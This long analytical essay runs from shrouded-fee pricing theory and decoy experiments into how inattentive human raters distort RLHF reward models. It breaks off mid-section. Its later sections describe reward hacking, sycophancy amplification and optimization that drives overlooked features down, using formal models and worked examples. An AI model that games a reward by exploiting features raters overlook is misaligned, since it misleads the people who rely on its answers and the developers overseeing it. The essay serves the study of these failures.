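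That does no harm when she chooses between the two plans, since a fee that both charge gives her no reason to prefer either. But it can mislead her about whether a plan is worth having at all. In salience theory, at δ = 0.5, plan A's $3 fee counted as $4 when plan B charged $1. When both charge $3, it counts as $2. If both companies then move a dollar from the price to the fee, each plan's true cost stays the same, but she judges it to be 67 cents cheaper. The companies can repeat this as long as the gap between the two prices stands out.

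If both companies instead charged a fee of 15 percent of the price, the fees would be $3 and $3.75. Their salience would be 0.06 and 0.05, the same as for the prices, because the formula depends only on proportions. Customers would have no reason to give the fee less weight than the price.

Yet in the supermarket experiment by Chetty and colleagues, shoppers gave less weight to sales tax, a percentage charge, until new tags displayed it. The tags didn't change any of the contrasts or ranges, so the formulas can explain the effect only if shoppers left the tax out of the comparison until they saw the tags. The way a cost is displayed can evidently matter independently of its size, but none of these formulas has a term for typeface or position on a page.

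The results also depend on which options the customer has in mind. If she includes buying no plan, with a price and a fee of zero, the average price becomes $15 and the average fee $2. The salience of plan A's fee then returns to 0.20, compared with 0.14 for its price. The fee now ranges from $0 to $3 and the price from $0 to $25, so the fee gets little weight under focusing and a lot under relative thinking. Bordalo and colleagues leave out the option of not buying unless they state otherwise, but Bushong and colleagues need it for some of their main examples. This dependence on the set of options makes the theories harder to refute, because a prediction that fails with one set may hold with another.

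Expectations also affect which features people overlook. In an extended version of their model, Bordalo and colleagues let customers compare prices with what they expected to pay. If all prices rise and customers expected it, as with wine in a restaurant, they become less sensitive to price differences. If the rise is a surprise, price stands out and they become more sensitive. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain why more drivers switch to a cheaper grade when petrol prices rise than the loss of income would account for. People could likewise notice a new fee on every plan at first, then overlook it once they are used to it.

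### What happens in experiments

Marketing researchers have long studied decoys, options that almost nobody wants but that change how people choose among the others. Bushong and colleagues give the example of a worker choosing between two jobs. One pays $100,000 with 199 days off, and the other pays $110,000 with 189. If she values a day off at $1,000, she likes them equally. Adding a third job that pays $120,000 with only 119 days off doubles the range of salaries but makes the range of days off eight times as wide. Under relative thinking, ten days off seem small compared with the wider range, so she prefers the $110,000 job. Under focusing, the third job draws her attention to days off, so she prefers the $100,000 job.

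In many laboratory studies, a decoy has made people more likely to choose the option it most resembles, called the target. This favours relative thinking, which predicts the $110,000 job. But the range may not be the whole explanation. In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) added another decoy inside the existing range. Models based on ranges alone predict that this would have no effect, but participants chose the target less often.

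Somerville tested the effect of the range more directly by varying the prices of high-quality and low-quality versions of several products. Participants could also buy neither. Somerville (2022), in *Supplement to "Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice"*, identifies combinations of prices at which nobody should choose one version, for example the high-quality one, so it can only be a decoy. If people gave price a fixed weight, raising the price of that version would not affect their choices. But according to Bondi and colleagues' review of the research, participants bought more when a higher price widened the range. The average participant would pay about 17 percent more for a product after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

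A decoy usually changes the average as well as the range, so these studies can't easily separate relative thinking from theories based on averages. To separate them, Bushong and colleagues offered online workers four contracts for a tedious job, counting symbols in a grid, and asked the workers to rank them. Two contracts were the same for everyone, one paying $2.20 for 14 grids and the other $2.80 for 18. The other two contracts widened the range of work for one group, from 2 grids to 30, and the range of pay for the other group, from $0.50 to $4.50. Average pay and workload were the same in both groups.

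Among people who saw the wide range of work, 46.3 percent preferred the contract with more pay and more work, compared with 35.5 percent of those who saw the wide range of pay. An extra 60 cents seems to have looked smaller next to an offer of $4.50, as relative thinking predicts. Salience theory predicts no difference, since the averages didn't change, and focusing theory predicts the opposite effect.

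Bushong and colleagues got similar answers to hypothetical questions. They asked people to imagine having spent half an hour in a store buying a $500 phone, with the chance to save $5 by filling in a 15-minute survey. When the scenario was that they had expected a price between $490 and $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes, 58 percent said they would fill in the survey. When they had expected a price between $190 and $810 and a visit of 15 to 45 minutes, 44 percent said they would.

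The evidence for relative thinking is mixed. Bondi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the contracts, using about 400 people in each group and slightly different tasks and payments, and the effect disappeared. With a wide range of work, 48.1 percent preferred the contract with less work, and with a wide range of pay, 47.3 percent did.

They then made the contracts more complicated, with four features instead of two. Besides counting symbols, workers would have to translate numbers into letters and wait for a button to appear on the screen. Now 43.4 percent preferred the contract with less counting when the amount of counting varied widely, compared with 30.5 percent when the pay varied widely. The gap of 12.9 percentage points is in the direction that focusing predicts.

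Time pressure had a similar effect. Bondi and colleagues reused the two-feature contracts and offered people a 50 pence bonus for ranking them within 30 seconds. The gap was 9.5 points, again in the direction of focusing. This result is less certain than the one for four features, because the increase from the version without a time limit could have arisen by chance about 8 percent of the time, and the researchers planned this test only after seeing their first results.

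It isn't clear why the two teams disagree about the simple contracts. Bushong and colleagues' workers ranked them in a median of 19 seconds, compared with 35 for Bondi and colleagues' workers. The first group may have been hurrying, but that would make the disagreement harder to explain, because hurrying pushed Bondi and colleagues' participants towards focusing. The work may also have mattered more in the original experiment, where the contracts required more of it and the grids were larger. Relative thinking in simple choices looks like a real effect that depends on details nobody has identified yet.

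Other experiments support focusing in choices with several parts. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2021) had people choose between series of payments on different dates. When the researchers added an option that widened the range of payments on the date when one series was strongest, more people chose that series. Bondi and colleagues describe a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and others in which people agreed to too much overtime when the work was spread over several days and the bonus came all at once. This arrangement raised their willingness to work by 22.4 percent more than ordinary impatience could explain.

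Bushong and colleagues had guessed something like this might happen. They suggest that people first pick out the few features with the widest ranges, then judge differences within those features in relative terms. In one version of their formula, if one feature has a range of 3 and four others have a range of 1, the first gets half of a person's attention and each of the others gets an eighth. A customer might then miss a $3 fee among a dozen features of a phone plan, yet care a lot about a $2 difference in fees once somebody points it out. This account would reconcile much of the evidence, but Bondi and colleagues' results support only the claim that people focus on the features with the widest ranges.

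There is reason to be careful about applying these results to fees. A customer can add a fee to a price in a few seconds because both are in dollars, but nobody can add up pounds, grids and minutes of waiting without deciding how much each is worth. In Andersson and colleagues' experiment, the payments were all in money. *Differences Attract* reports that the effect shrank when people saw the options as numbers instead of graphs, and when they had to wait before answering. Focusing may therefore matter less for a fee that customers can add to the price than for costs that come at different times or in different units.

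### Three ways to hide a cost

Someone can hide a cost by leaving it out of the description. All of these theories begin with a list of features, and a feature that isn't on the list gets no weight. In the sparsity model, though, customers assume a missing fee is the usual amount, so leaving it out benefits only firms that charge more than that. Rational inattention also limits the tactic, because customers who think a missing fee might be large have reason to look for it. Leaving out a cost works best when the cost is unusual enough that nobody thinks to ask about it.

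Splitting a cost into small pieces is a riskier tactic. It should work on customers who focus on wide ranges, and on those in the sparsity model if they judge each piece separately and find each too small to bother with. It backfires on relative thinkers, and a firm would do better to combine its fees into one or fold them into a larger price. In salience theory, splitting doesn't change the contrast if rivals split their fees in the same way, since a third of $3 is still three times a third of $1. The effect is unclear under rational inattention. If the pieces rise and fall together, a customer who finds one can guess the rest, but if she has to look up each one, she may give up.

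The experiments suggest that splitting is more likely to work when the choice is already complicated or the customer is in a hurry. Splitting also adds features, so it could make a simple choice complicated enough for focusing to begin. That is a guess, because the extra features in Bondi and colleagues' experiment were new kinds of work rather than pieces of an existing kind.

The theories agree most about the third tactic, which is to give every option the same cost. Customers then see no contrast or range in that cost and learn nothing by comparing it. A company can do this alone when customers are choosing only among its own products, for example by adding the same fee to every plan, but not when they are also looking at other companies. If one plan has a $3 fee and its rival has none, the salience formula gives the missing fee the highest possible value, 1, and "no fees" becomes the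 rival's most noticeable feature. Heidhues and colleagues found that a bank can profit when others copy its hidden charges. If salience theory is right, copying also helps to keep those charges hidden.

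## What does a reward model learn from raters who overlook things?

Suppose two summaries of a contract are almost identical, except that one gives the wrong deadline for cancelling. A hundred raters compare them and split evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means equal scores, so the reward model treats the summaries as equally good. If the raters had checked the deadline against the contract, nearly all of them might have chosen the correct summary.

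Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two outputs are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Raters split near 50–50 on both kinds. Letting raters declare a tie doesn't tell the two kinds apart, because a rater who missed the wrong deadline would also call the summaries equal. Raters may also have no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who have to rate greetings or routine factual exchanges will give an answer just to complete the task, and that forced choices conceal their uncertainty.

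Xing represents a rater's choice with the formula

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β(R(A) − R(B))

R is an output's true value, the value a rater would give it after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is zero if the rater learns nothing about the difference, and rises as she learns more. The default term η covers whatever else pushes her towards A, such as its format or its position on the screen. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair. When β = 1 and η = 0, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, where β is the inverse of a parameter for how hard information is to acquire, but assumes the formula rather than fully deriving it.

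The multiplier applies to the whole difference between two outputs, whereas the attention weight m applies to one feature. Fixed feature weights still fit the formula. In the earlier example of an answer that gained clarity and lost accuracy, the true difference was −2 and the log odds were 0.4, which the formula gives with β = 1 and a default of 2.4 in favour of the revised answer.

If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, inattention does little harm, because all the scores shrink in proportion and their order stays the same. Fixed feature weights do more harm, because they in effect add a bonus to each output's true value for the flaws that raters overlook and subtract a penalty for the merits they overlook. Scores with these adjustments can reproduce the raters' choices perfectly. A developer who checked how well the reward model predicted those choices would find nothing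 wrong, even though it ranked some pairs in the wrong order.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

A different problem arises when attention varies between pairs. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. A small number, ε, sets the scale, and the last column gives the results for ε = 0.4.

| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Raters choosing the better answer |
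|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce these results. If A leads B by ε and B leads C by 5ε, then A should lead C by 6ε, but it leads by only ε, so the fitted scores have to be a compromise.

When each pair gets the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting scores are those that predict the right total number of wins for each answer. For small differences, the probability of winning is close to one half plus a quarter of the log odds, so matching total wins means matching total log odds. With C's score set to zero and a and b as the scores of A and B, this gives

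(a − b) + a = ε + ε

(b − a) + b = −ε + 5ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best answer and most raters prefer it to B.

At ε = 0.4, with 100 comparisons per pair, A wins about 120 times, B 128 and C 52. B overtakes A because it wins easily against C. This could happen if B and C shared a format that made C's faults obvious, while A's different layout made it hard to compare with either.

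The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer asks raters to compare. Without comparisons between B and C, the fitted scores would rank A first and B and C equal, even if the raters were just as attentive.

Xing chose the numbers in this example to show that a reversal is possible, so they don't indicate how often reversals happen. They are fairly extreme, since raters are ten times as attentive when comparing B and C as when comparing A and C. A real reward model also generalises from many different requests instead of learning a separate score for each answer, and few of its training comparisons form triangles like this one.

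### Why more labels may not help

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a revised answer to the original, which corresponds to log odds of 0.4. At least three explanations fit:

- The revision is better by 0.4, and raters are fully attentive (β = 1).
- The revision is better by 2, but raters barely notice (β = 0.2).
- The revision is worse by 2, and a default of 2.4 outweighs the difference.

Collecting more votes would measure the 60 percent more precisely but wouldn't help choose between these explanations. Xing proves more generally that for any values of the outputs and any attention multipliers, there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly. A larger reward model has the same difficulty, because the choices don't contain the missing information. If there are no defaults, the majority choice shows which of two outputs is better, but not by how much. Ordinary sales figures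 have the same limitation, which is why Chetty and colleagues had to put the sales tax on the shelf labels.

Inattention increases the number of labels a developer needs, even when the developer knows β and there are no defaults. The Fisher information that one label gives about the difference in value is β²q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing A. Near an even split, a label with a tenth of the attention therefore carries a hundredth of the information. Suppose one output is better by 1 unit, and the developer wants at most a 5 percent chance of picking the wrong one. Xing's lower bound on the number of labels is 4 if β is 1, 325 if β is 0.1, and about 32,400 if β is 0.01. If β is zero, no number is enough. A developer may do better to buy a few careful comparisons than many hurried ones.

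Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but not errors that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long periods of stressful or distressing work might change which responses raters prefer, and that raters under the same conditions might change in the same way. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet shown that the effect occurs. The statistical argument still applies to any shared error, such as overlooking a deadline in a contract. Checking whether raters agree would not expose the error, because the raters who made it would agree with one another.

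Labels can also depend on what raters believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive along a cliff edge or take a longer, safer road. A rater who thinks the car will always drive perfectly prefers the cliff route, while one who expects mistakes prefers the longer road. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities. A developer who saw only the choices could mistake a belief about the car's abilities for a view about which route is better.

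### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

If attention varies between pairs, real votes should contain inconsistencies like the one in the three-answer example. Xing looked for them in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The items in this test are whole models instead of single answers. Xing dropped ties, which were 31 percent of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models.

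The test measures the cyclic share, which is the part of the squared log odds that no set of scores can reproduce. It is 31 percent in the three-answer example and was 4.2 percent in the Chatbot Arena votes. Random variation in votes also produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent across these simulations, and fewer than 1 percent of them reached 4.2 percent (p = 0.008).

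The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. It weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and disappeared when Xing also included pairs with few votes. The inconsistency is small. After a rough correction for noise, using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, whereas predicting a vote perfectly would gain up to one bit.

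Even a clear result would not establish that inattention was the cause, as Xing acknowledges, because the data combine votes from different people on different requests. If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though each voter is consistent and fully attentive.

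The test would also miss inattention shared by all voters, which is the kind most like inattention to a shrouded attribute. If every voter gave accuracy a weight of 0.2, a single score could reproduce their votes and there would be no excess cycles. A low cyclic share is therefore weak evidence that voters overlook little.

### What response times and gaze can add

Choices alone can't separate value from attention, so it might help to record how raters make them. Xing tested this with data from a 2017 experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known for every choice.

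People varied widely in how strongly they responded to the same difference. The slope relating the difference to their log odds, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Attention, eyesight and effort could all contribute to this variation. If raters of AI outputs vary this much and different raters judge different pairs, the multipliers will vary between pairs too.

Response times carried more information than choices about how much closer one bar was to the target. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer. It carried only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. This is very little for one choice, but it could add up over many.

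For a given true difference between the bars, looking at one bar for an extra second was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as the increase for one step of true difference. Looking longer may have made people favour a bar, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already going to choose.

This is harder to apply to chatbots. Nothing about the bars was hidden, so a slow choice suggested a small difference between them. But a rater who never thinks to check a contract's deadline won't necessarily take longer when the deadline is wrong. Response times may help identify close comparisons and careless raters, but they don't reliably reveal errors that nobody looked for.

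### What raters miss in a model's answers

More direct evidence comes from checking raters' work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less.

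This measures the effect of errors that crowdworkers noticed. To find out how many they missed, Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,500 outputs, in which hidden instructions changed the models' tone. They then checked 300 of the outputs carefully themselves. The table gives the percentage that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
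|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Respond cautiously and uncertainly | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Respond authoritatively and persuasively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in about a fifth as many outputs as the researchers did when there was no instruction, and about a tenth as many when the tone was assertive. They rated the cautious answers as less accurate than the ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer errors in them, apparently because these answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

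The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs for every type of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical check took less than three minutes. Attention to accuracy was low even among people looking for errors, and it may be lower still among raters who only choose the answer they prefer.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between the groups. The 300 outputs they checked were spread over five conditions, four with a hidden instruction and one without. With only about 60 outputs per condition, the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent could easily be chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't neutral judges. The crowdworkers' figures seem to combine several people's answers by majority, in which case an error that only one person caught wouldn't count.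 But these problems are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

Two other results suggest that raters form a general impression and let it affect their judgement of details. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an output written for a different request, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also marked it as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be accurate. The overall scores of people who had just checked for errors also followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. The checklist seems to have worked somewhat like the tax labels in the supermarket, by reminding raters of something they would otherwise have given less weight.

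### Length

Raters can see an answer's length without reading it. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, longer outputs received higher scores until the text began to repeat itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model following the rule "prefer the longer answer" would match 57.1 percent of human choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent in PRISM, another preference dataset. It also cites research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

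A match of 57 percent is only slightly better than chance, and longer answers may deserve to win more often because they contain more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating length from quality. They instructed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then had practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compare them. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to decide and preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9 percent of comparisons, but that answer was also the longer one 99.3 percent of the time.

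Yang and colleagues then had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the best ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs. They had chosen the better answer in 70.3 percent of the original pairs, and now chose it in 43.7 percent. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66 percent, and everything else for 7 points.

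That split isn't a clean measure of bias. The rewritten answers may have covered more of the relevant law, which would be a good reason for the lawyers to prefer them. The size of the length gap also mattered little in the original comparisons, where the better answer won 64 percent of the time when the gap was smallest and 66 percent when it was largest. Still, these were experienced professionals judging work in their own field, and changing the length reversed their average preference.

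The lawyers also scored answers against detailed checklists that other legal experts had written. Scoring took a median of 4.73 minutes per answer, and the higher-level answer came out ahead in only 54.2 percent of comparisons. The checklists may have missed what made the better answers better, or they may have stopped the lawyers from rewarding length, which was nearly indistinguishable from quality in these data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether a checklist makes raters more accurate.

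### How faithfully reward models copy raters

The argument so far assumes that a reward model reproduces its raters' judgements, including their mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this by altering responses, for example by adding structure, jargon or vague statements, and comparing how often people and reward models preferred the altered version. The four reward models were all trained on versions of one large public preference dataset. Their preferences were closest to people's on structure, with a gap of about 15 percent, but they favoured jargon and vague statements considerably more than people did.

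A reward model can therefore give high scores to something that the people in the comparison did not like. Its training data may have contained few examples in which a jargon-filled answer lost, or jargon may have appeared mostly in answers that raters preferred for other reasons. More attentive raters would not necessarily fix the second problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that reward models can pick up, including paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks.

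Length bias can also favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be short or long. An older model based on DeBERTa, a language model, gave wordy answers higher scores, while some of the best recent ones gave them lower scores. Developers have known about length bias for years, and some corrections for it seem to have gone too far.

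Length is also unusually easy to correct for, because a program can count words. To correct for false statements in the same way, a developer would first have to find them, which takes the checking that the raters didn't do.

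## Does training worsen whatever the reward leaves out?

Training on raters' judgements puts pressure on an overlooked feature only if making it worse brings something that raters notice. Take a change to a model's answers with a visible gain g and a hidden cost c, both measured in true value. If raters give the visible feature a weight of 1 and the hidden one a weight of m, the change raises the score when

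g > mc

and does net harm when

g < c

Changes that meet both conditions raise the score and leave the user worse off. No change meets both when m = 1. When m = 0.2, a change that reduces accuracy by 10 units raises the score but does net harm if it adds between 2 and 10 units of clarity. If raters underweight the visible feature too, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two weights.

Inattention also causes training to miss improvements. At m = 0.2, a change that makes answers slightly less clear raises the score only if the gain in accuracy is more than five times the loss in clarity.

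Both problems arise only when the two features compete. If an answer can become clearer without losing accuracy, c is zero and the change does no harm. If a change worsens the hidden feature without improving the visible one, it lowers the score, unless m is exactly zero, in which case it has no effect on the score.

### How far the trades go

One harmful trade does not mean that the hidden feature will keep getting worse. Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide between a visible and a hidden feature, and each feature is worth the square root of the effort it gets. Returns then diminish, so each further unit of effort adds less. The highest score comes from moving effort to the visible feature until the next unit's gain there is only m times the loss on the hidden feature. With v units on the visible feature and h on the hidden one, this happens at

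1/(2√v) = m/(2√h), or h = m²v

| Weight on the hidden feature (m) | Visible effort | Hidden effort | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Halving the weight cuts hidden effort by more than half but reduces true value by only about 5 percent, because the first units of effort moved are worth nearly as much in their new place. At m = 0.1 the loss is 23 percent. A rater with that weight would see the change as a clear improvement, scoring the even split 7.8 and the new one 10.0.

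When trade-offs are linear, the highest score comes from putting all the effort into one feature. Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to the visible feature or 1.5 to the hidden one, however much each already has. If m is above two thirds, all the effort goes to the hidden feature. If m is below two thirds, it all goes to the visible feature, the hidden one falls to its floor, and true value drops from 150 to 100. A small drop in attention can therefore shift all the effort away from the hidden feature if it takes m below two thirds.

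### Paying for what can be measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the same problem in employment, where an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would teach the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

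In the model, the teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. If we leave out the cost of making her pay uncertain, the best bonus for a unit of basic skills is

bonus = B₁ − dB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of another unit of basic skills and of thinking skills, and d is the amount of thinking skills that the teacher drops for each unit of basic skills she adds. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking skills, the bonus should be 6. If it displaces one and a quarter units, the bonus should be zero, even if the test is a perfectly accurate measure of basic skills.

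The two kinds of teaching might also help each other. If teaching an extra unit of basic skills also adds a quarter of a unit of thinking skills, d is −0.25 and the bonus rises to 12. The employer then has more reason to reward the measured task, because work on it also improves the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure but whose attention to detail she can't. They assume the job is worthless without any attention to detail. They also assume the contractor is willing to work a certain amount without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides his time. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads him to neglect detail entirely, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price.

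This extreme result depends on the contractor's indifference. If he took some pride in detail, a small bonus would do the homeowner little harm. A language model may have something comparable to that pride, though it has no working hours to divide. After its first stage of training, it produces many accurate statements without being rewarded for them, but it isn't clear how well that accuracy holds up once developers begin to reward something else.

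Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the employment model to AI training. In their version, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among many features, and its evaluators cover only some of them. A share λ of its behaviour responds to the evaluation, and the rest follows the developer's true aims. The effective weights are

covered feature: λr + (1 − λ)w

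uncovered feature: (1 − λ)w

where w is the feature's true weight and r is its weight in the evaluation. If λ is 0.8 and both w and r are 1, a covered feature has a weight of 1 and an uncovered one has a weight of 0.2. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered features never get more effort than they would in the ideal allocation, and get less whenever every feature receives some. They conclude that this distortion is a structural result of training and not a bug that developers can fix.

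But the proof compares the trained system with an ideal one, not with the system before training. Training may also raise the total amount of effort, or make the same effort more productive, so a feature can get less effort than it ideally should and still improve. In the square-root example, suppose a system starts with 100 units of effort split evenly, and training raises the total to 300. At m = 0.5, the hidden feature gets 60 units, which is far below the ideal of 150 but more than the 50 it had before. At m = 0.1, it gets only 3 units, so it gets worse despite the larger total.

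Wang and Huang assume that each feature depends on its own separate effort, but they accept that careful reasoning, for example, might improve both accuracy and coherence. They argue that such links reduce the distortion but don't remove it unless every feature the reward leaves out is perfectly correlated with one it covers. They are right that the result still falls short of the ideal, but even an imperfect link can be enough to stop a feature from getting worse.

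They also argue that coverage shrinks as developers give systems more tools, such as a web browser or a database, because tools can fail in combination. Suppose each tool adds one feature to check and each pair of tools adds another. Five tools then create 15 features, and fifty tools create 1,275. A developer who can check three features per tool would cover all of them with five tools but only about 12 percent with fifty.

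This depends on how one counts features, and a test of the finished work can catch many bad combinations without listing them. Wang and Huang reply that an evaluator who gives a single overall score controls only one dimension of quality. Their reply isn't convincing, because true value in their own model is also a single number, and training on it would produce the ideal allocation, so the problem comes from the weights that go into the score.

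### When a feature has no weight at all

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited.

Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

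This can happen without making the person worse off, if the floors are high or the omitted attributes don't matter much. The second theorem covers cases where the person does end up worse off. It requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy contains. Each further gain in the proxy adds less value or takes more to achieve, while the omitted attribute keeps falling.

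Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

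Suppose the system starts with 2 units of revenue, 3 of engagement quality, and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total true value of 17. Because some resources are unused, optimization can at first raise revenue and engagement quality without reducing anything else. True value could climb as high as 20, with 5 units of each. If optimization continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality end at 7.1 each, and true value falls to 14.1. The same proxy can therefore raise or lower true value, depending on when the developer stops optimizing.

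The theorems need strong assumptions. Every attribute has to compete for resources, at least once all resources are in use. The machine must maximise the proxy, and nobody can revise the proxy while it does so. The omitted attributes must also have a weight of exactly zero, which describes work hidden from raters better than it describes errors they sometimes catch. In the square-root example, a weight of 0.1 was enough to keep the hidden feature just above its floor, but it wouldn't have been with linear trade-offs.

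Relaxing the assumptions changes the result. If the machine can keep every omitted attribute at its original level, each gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain. But the designers would have to protect attributes they may not have thought of.

Designers could also revise the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use, leads to improvement near the starting point, provided the machine doesn't destroy anything without a gain in the proxy. The designers then have to choose a new proxy before the system moves too far. Real developers do revise their reward models and collect new comparisons, so the theorem about a fixed proxy describes what happens if they stop, or if their revisions keep omitting the same attribute.

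### Starting from an existing model

Language models already produce a range of answers before preference training begins, and the usual penalty keeps them fairly close to it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this means for any behaviour, with sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, as their main case. The ideal result of such training is a model in which

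new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

where k is the strength of the optimization, and a weaker penalty means a higher k. The average amount of any feature then changes by its covariance with exp(k × score) in the original model's answers, divided by the average of exp(k × score). So the feature's own weight in the score doesn't settle the matter. What counts is whether the original model's high-scoring answers tend to have more of the feature or less.

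Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers contain a wrong date, and raters never check dates. The table shows the share of answers with a wrong date after training if such answers score a fixed amount higher than the others, the same, or lower.

| Score of answers with a wrong date, relative to the others | Share with a wrong date at k = 1 | At k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher | 40% | 83% |
| The same | 20% | 20% |
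| 1 point lower | 8% | 1% |

All three rows are possible even though dates have no weight in the reward. Raters may like specific answers, which contain more dates and so more wrong ones, in which case training makes date errors more common. Or they may like well-organized answers, and the reasoning that produces those may also produce correct dates, in which case training reduces date errors even though no rater noticed them.

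A feature that varies little in the original model's answers is also safer. If only 1 percent of answers had a wrong date, a lead of 1 point at k = 1 would raise that to 2.7 percent, compared with the rise from 20 to 40 percent in the table. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. But a low starting rate protects only against moderate pressure, since at k = 3 the same lead would raise the 1 percent to 17 percent.

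The effect can even reverse as optimization increases. Suppose sound answers all score 1, while 90 percent of flawed answers score 0 and the other 10 percent score 4, so flawed answers average 0.4. If flawed answers start at 20 percent of the total, light optimization (k = 0.1) reduces them to 19 percent, but k = 1 raises them to 37 percent, because the few that score 4 become much more likely. A developer who trained lightly and found no harm couldn't assume that heavier training would be safe.

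These figures describe an optimum that real training algorithms only approximate. Training adjusts a model's parameters and can't change each answer separately, so it may also shift features that this calculation would leave alone. Even so, the calculation describes RLHF better than the assumption that training pushes every omitted feature to its minimum. The penalty limits how far the probabilities of answers move but doesn't protect any particular feature, so an overlooked flaw can still become a good deal more common if it often accompanies features that raters like.

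### When the rater can't see the work

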